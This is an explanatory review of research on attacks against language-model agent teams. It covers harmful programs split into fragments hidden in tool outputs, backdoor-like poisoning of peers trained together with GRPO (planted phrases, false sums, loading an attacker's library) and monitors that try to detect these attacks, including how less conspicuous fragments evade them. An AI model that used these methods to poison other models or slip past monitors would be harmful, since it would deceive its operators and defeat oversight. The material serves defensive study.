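In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu and colleagues split a harmful program into fragments and hid them in the tools that a team's agents use, without poisoning any model. Each tool still does its normal job, but its result also carries a fragment, which ends up in the agent's memory. After the team finishes, the attacker collects the fragments and combines them into a working program. In the experiments, this program copied made-up private data to an isolated store.

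The attacker tampers with the tools and leaves the weights of the agents' language models unchanged. The models have learned no hidden behaviour, so none of them is a backdoored policy, and a scan of their weights or internal activity would find no planted backdoor. The attacker splits the payload, which is the harmful content itself, whereas Hao, Tong and Xiao and their colleagues split the trigger. Co-Trojan also uses fragments, but its attackers train them into policies.

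Zhu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two benchmarks with 100 tasks each. In one, agents manage different tables of a database. In the other, agents with four roles gather information, analyse it, do engineering work and write reports. The attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on the database tasks and 95% to 100% on the role-based tasks. The teams' accuracy on their real tasks changed by no more than five percentage points.

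On a harder set of database problems, where the teams solved only 48% to 72% of tasks without an attack, the attack's success rate fell to between 51% and 77%. The attack works only if the agents carry out their instructions and call the right tools, so teams that struggle with the task also fail to complete the attack.

The attacker also has to write part of the user's instruction. The normal tasks did not lead the agents to use the necessary tools, so Zhu and colleagues added a harmless-looking subtask that did. When the tools were poisoned but the instruction was unchanged, the attack's success rate stayed close to zero.

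The near-perfect results are for an attacker who can alter several tools, influence the instruction and read the agents' memories after the run. Someone with this access might be able to steal the data more simply. Splitting the program between tools mainly helps it avoid inspection, since no single tool contains all of it. But Zhu and colleagues did not test any defences, so their success rates apply only when nobody is looking for the attack.

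### Language models that learn from one another

In all of these studies, each model finishes training before the team starts work. A group of language models that learn together by reinforcement learning would be closer to the StarCraft experiments. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied one such group, in which several participants answer questions, share their answers and each train a model on all the shared answers.

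The training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a relative of the PPO algorithm behind MAPPO. The models produce a group of answers to the same question, and a fixed rule gives each answer a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If six of twelve answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1.

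Training applies this single number to every word of the answer. An attacker can therefore share a correct solution with an unwanted sentence in the middle, and the other models learn the sentence along with the mathematics.

In the main experiments, the attacker controlled one of four participants, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. After about 40 rounds of training, the honest participants' models inserted the phrase "Hail to the Thief" into nearly all their solutions. In a second attack, they wrote that 2 + 2 = 5 in about 90% of the relevant cases. A third attack made them load the attacker's software library in more than half of their programs, and a fourth more than doubled the length of their answers.

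As in the supply-chain attack in *Fox in the Henhouse*, nobody tampers with the honest participants' rewards. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO normally gives an attacker little to poison, because it uses rules instead of human judgments about which answer is better. Sharing answers with untrusted participants gives an attacker another way to poison the training.

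Unlike the StarCraft attacks, these involve models that do not work on a joint task, so one model's failure does not make the others fail, and most of the planted behaviour is permanent instead of triggered by a secret cue. The false sum comes closest to a backdoor because it appears only when a problem involves 2 and 2, but any ordinary arithmetic test would reveal it.

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. A participant can check how probable each shared answer is under its own model, which works best when everyone uses the same model, or use another language model to reject suspicious answers. Together these stopped every attack except the one that lengthens answers, since an honest participant may also write a long correct solution.

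## Detecting split attacks while language-model agents are running

Zhu and colleagues hid pieces of a program in the tools of a language-model team but did not test whether a monitor could catch the attack. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack and measured how soon a monitor could detect it while the agents were still working. The attacker combines the pieces only after the agents have finished, so an alarm during the run can still prevent the harm.

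### Recording when each fragment arrives

The rebuilt team has a manager agent and three sub-agents, which work at the same time. In one tool environment, the sub-agents look up employees, projects and salaries in a database. In the other, they call services for weather, news and geography. Four tools each add an encrypted fragment to their results, and the attack needs all four fragments to assemble its program, which is a harmless stand-in.

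The researchers ran about 100 tasks with clean tools and the same tasks with poisoned ones, for each of five open-weight models in each environment. This produced 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps each. The logs record the step at which each fragment arrived and whether the program later ran.

No fragment arrived in 1,101 of the runs. The attack succeeded in 428 (43.6%) of the other 981, where at least one fragment arrived. The success rate ranged from 14.5% to 72.1% across models, and larger models were more vulnerable. This may be because weaker models more often skipped one of the four tool calls, which may also explain why Zhu and colleagues had higher success rates with stronger models.

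The attack's success rate also depended on the tools. Against one model, it was 84% with the information services and 19% with the database. Against another, it was 62.7% with the information services and 80% with the database.

### Scoring a run as it grows

The monitor reads the log from the first step to the current one, which is called a prefix of the run, and estimates the probability that the run will end in a successful attack. After each new step, it scores the longer prefix. If $p_N$ is the score after $N$ steps and $\tau$ is the threshold, the alarm comes at step

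$$N^* = \min \{ N : p_N > \tau \}$$

The scores come from gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The main version uses 22 statistics of the text that the tools return. One of the most important is the entropy of the characters:

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of the text made up of character $c$. A text that repeats one character has entropy 0, and one that uses 64 characters equally often has entropy 6. Ordinary language falls in between because some letters are much more common than others. Encrypted text uses its characters more evenly, so an encrypted fragment raises the entropy of the result that contains it.

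Other researchers use growing prefixes to predict mistakes. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this online auditing. After every step, the auditor must either let the run continue or raise an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs on four benchmarks, with a nominal limit of 10% on false alarms. *CURA* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, reports catching 42.3% of failures a median of 31 steps before the end, with false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. These monitors learn from runs in which the agents failed at their task. But agents can complete the task correctly in a run with hidden fragments, so checking their answer would not reveal the fragments.

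### Almost no warning before the first fragment

Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained one detector on prefixes of every length and another only on complete runs. Of the alarms that the prefix-trained detector raised on successful attacks, only 0.9% came before the first fragment arrived. For the other detector, the figure was 0.5%. The clean and poisoned runs used the same instructions, so neither detector had any basis for telling them apart until a fragment arrived.

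Once fragments were arriving, the prefix-trained detector flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, a median of twelve steps before the end. It usually reacted at the first step of the run. The detector trained on complete runs reacted later, typically six steps after the first fragment at the lowest threshold:

| Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Median step of alarm | Median steps left | False alarms, no fragments | False alarms, fragments but failed attack |
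|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 5 | 0.4% | 30.7% |
| 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 4 | 0.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 3 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Without a record of when an attack began, we can't tell whether an early alarm was prompt detection or chance. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures alarm timing for another kind of split attack, in which a user divides a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. With false alarms limited to 10%, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of these attacks, but the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack in only 14% to 50% of them. Most of the other first alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

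### Why there are two false-alarm rates

The prefix-trained detector raised alarms on 1.1% of the runs without fragments, but on 27.6% of all the runs that counted as safe. The second rate is higher because Fernandez Arias and colleagues call a run unsafe only if the attacker's program was assembled and executed. The 1,654 safe runs therefore include 553 in which fragments arrived but the attack failed.

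The two percentages work out to about 12 alarms among the 1,101 runs without fragments and about 444 among the 553 failed attacks (roughly 80%). When the first fragment arrives, the detector cannot determine whether the other three will follow, so a detector that reacts immediately will flag both failed and successful attacks.

An operator would probably want to know about the failed attacks, since someone has tampered with the tools. The 1.1% rate is a better guide to how often the detector would interrupt an untouched system. Even at that rate, the detector would raise about eleven false alarms for every real one if only one run in 1,000 contained fragments.

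*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream agent monitors were on safe runs. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and repeated false alarms can make people less willing to respond to the next. About 52% of the prefix-trained detector's alarms were also on runs labelled safe, but nearly all of those runs contained fragments. Two monitors with the same false-alarm rate can therefore create very different amounts of wasted work.

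False alarms are also hard to define when an agent refuses a harmful request. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm, although the user had tried to cause it.

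### Whether one observation is enough

A detector that reads the whole prefix could combine weak evidence from several agents. To test whether it needed to combine evidence, Fernandez Arias and colleagues compared it with a detector that receives only the current observation. The same score can mean different things in different detectors, so they set each detector's threshold to allow false alarms on about 1% of runs without fragments. The actual false-alarm rates were 1.0% to 1.7%.

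They also tested a second set of logs in which the fragments stood out less. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector flagged, with and without access to the length of the observations:

| Detector | Length of observations | Original fragments | Less conspicuous fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | available | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Whole prefix | withheld | 99.5% | 44.4% |
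| One observation | available | 100% | 77.8% |
| One observation | withheld | 93.7% | 30.4% |

Looking at earlier steps made little difference to detecting the original fragments. Encrypted text attached to an ordinary tool result is conspicuous by itself, and it also makes the result longer. A detector can flag a planted fragment even though splitting the program hides what the program does.

The less conspicuous fragments still made the results longer, which could be detected from a single observation. The single-observation detector did better than the prefix detector when both could use length, and fell behind, by 30.4% to 44.4%, only when neither could. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proved that the performance of a detector restricted to one fragment is limited by how much that fragment differs from normal traffic.

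The advantage of reading earlier steps also depended on the tools. When length was withheld, the prefix detector did better for all five models in the database environment but worse for four of them with the information services. The overall lead of 14 percentage points therefore doesn't show that longer context generally helps.

The 44.4% figure estimates what might remain detectable if the length of the results gave no sign of an attack. In these logs, the fragments did affect length, and a real defender would have no reason to ignore it. The estimate is also approximate, because other statistics of a text can vary with its length.

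Losing these cues also delayed the alarm. When the researchers removed length as a cue, the median alarm for the detector trained on complete runs moved from step 7 to step 12 on the less conspicuous fragments. The detector flagged only 22.3% of the attacks before the fourth fragment arrived. It flagged 98.6% before the end of the run, but that test used a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of the 1% limit on false alarms, so the figure is not comparable with 44.4%.

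### Why general safety monitors missed the attack

Fernandez Arias and colleagues also tried three monitors they had not trained on the attack. Two were small language models asked to label each run as safe or unsafe. The third was the guardrail from *AgentDoG* (2026), a model designed to find agent actions that are unsafe, or that seem safe but are unreasonable.

| Monitor | Correct labels | Successful attacks flagged | Share of alarms on successful attacks |
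|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every run safe | 79.4% | 0% | no alarms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% | 56.3% | 18.6% |
| AgentDoG | 25.9% | 93.2% | 20.9% |

AgentDoG caught most of the attacks only because it flagged 91.8% of all runs. Successful attacks made up 20.6% of the runs, so randomly flagged runs would have been successful attacks about as often as the runs AgentDoG flagged.

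These monitors look for bad behaviour, but the agents behaved normally, calling the right tools and answering the user's question while the fragments accumulated in their memory. BehaviorGuard, which looks for drift in an agent's actions, would probably have the same difficulty.

General guardrails can also struggle with attacks that do change behaviour. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a version of AgentDoG judged complete runs better than the model it was built from, but individual steps worse. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor asked to assess the overall intent of the tasks did little better than chance at detecting malicious instructions in tool results, but the same model was nearly perfect when asked to assess the agent's current action. Neither approach suits a hidden fragment, because the task and the actions both look innocent. The monitor would have to examine the data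 that the tools return.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained three anomaly detectors only on clean runs, and all three also performed poorly. The detectors averaged their statistics over the whole run, so a strong signal in one or two steps could disappear among the normal ones. They also had no examples showing which kinds of unusual text mattered.

### Moving the detector to different tools

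The gradient-boosting detector worked well on 300 new runs with unfamiliar tasks, as long as the tools were the same. It did much worse when the researchers trained it in one tool environment and tested it in the other. They compared it with Qwen3-4B, a small language model fine-tuned on the text of the runs.

The F1 score in the table combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe run, so 0.5 is chance:

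| Test | Gradient boosting, F1 | Gradient boosting, ranking | Fine-tuned model, F1 | Fine-tuned model, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same environments | 0.886 | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| New tasks | 0.891 | 0.983 | 0.849 | 0.988 |
| Services to database | 0.000 | 0.864 | 0.531 | 0.886 |
| Database to services | 0.647 | 0.896 | 0.639 | 0.951 |

The detector's F1 was zero because its threshold was too high for the new environment, but it still usually gave successful attacks higher scores than safe runs (ranking score 0.864). Normal database tables have different text statistics from normal weather or news results, so a threshold that suits one environment can be far too high in the other. An operator might recover much of the lost performance by resetting the threshold on clean runs with the new tools, which would not require examples of the attack.

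The fine-tuned model transferred better from services to the database, but took 4.76 hours to train, compared with seconds for gradient boosting. It still transferred poorly on less conspicuous fragments, with an F1 score of 0.457 from services to the database and 0.247 in the other direction.

In the timing test on these fragments, the fine-tuned model flagged all 428 successful attacks, at a median of step 2. This result may be too optimistic, because the researchers had trained the model on 80% of a pooled set of runs that may have included many of these attacks.

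### What has to hold for an alarm to help

The defence depends on a trusted gate between the agents and whatever processes their memory after the run, because without the gate an alarm would not stop the attack. In the study, the attacker controls some of the tools and the program that assembles the fragments, but cannot interfere with the monitor or the gate.

The gate makes the twelve-step lead less important, because assembly cannot begin until the run is over, and an alarm at the last step would prevent it just as well as one at the first. An operator could wait for the complete log, check it once and then decide whether to release the agents' memory. This would give the detector more evidence and might reduce false alarms. An early alarm would save computation, but it would be essential only against an attack that could assemble its program during the run. The study does not include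 such an attack.

Gates that check actions during a run can block legitimate work. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that checks who authorised a tool call and where its data came from before allowing it. The gate uses fixed rules, so misleading text cannot make it approve a call. But it denied at least one request in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work also moves data between files and tools.

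The detection results cover one family of attacks, two sets of tools and five models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Models larger than these might complete the attack more often, as the larger models in this group did. The simple detectors rely mainly on the tools' results, so they might still work with stronger agents, but the study does not test this.

The results for less conspicuous fragments are also less direct than the others, because the researchers edited the logs of finished runs and no agent ever read the altered text. An agent that read it might react in a way that disrupts the attack or gives a monitor something new to detect. Rerunning the agents with the altered fragments would show whether the attack still succeeds and whether the detection rates hold.
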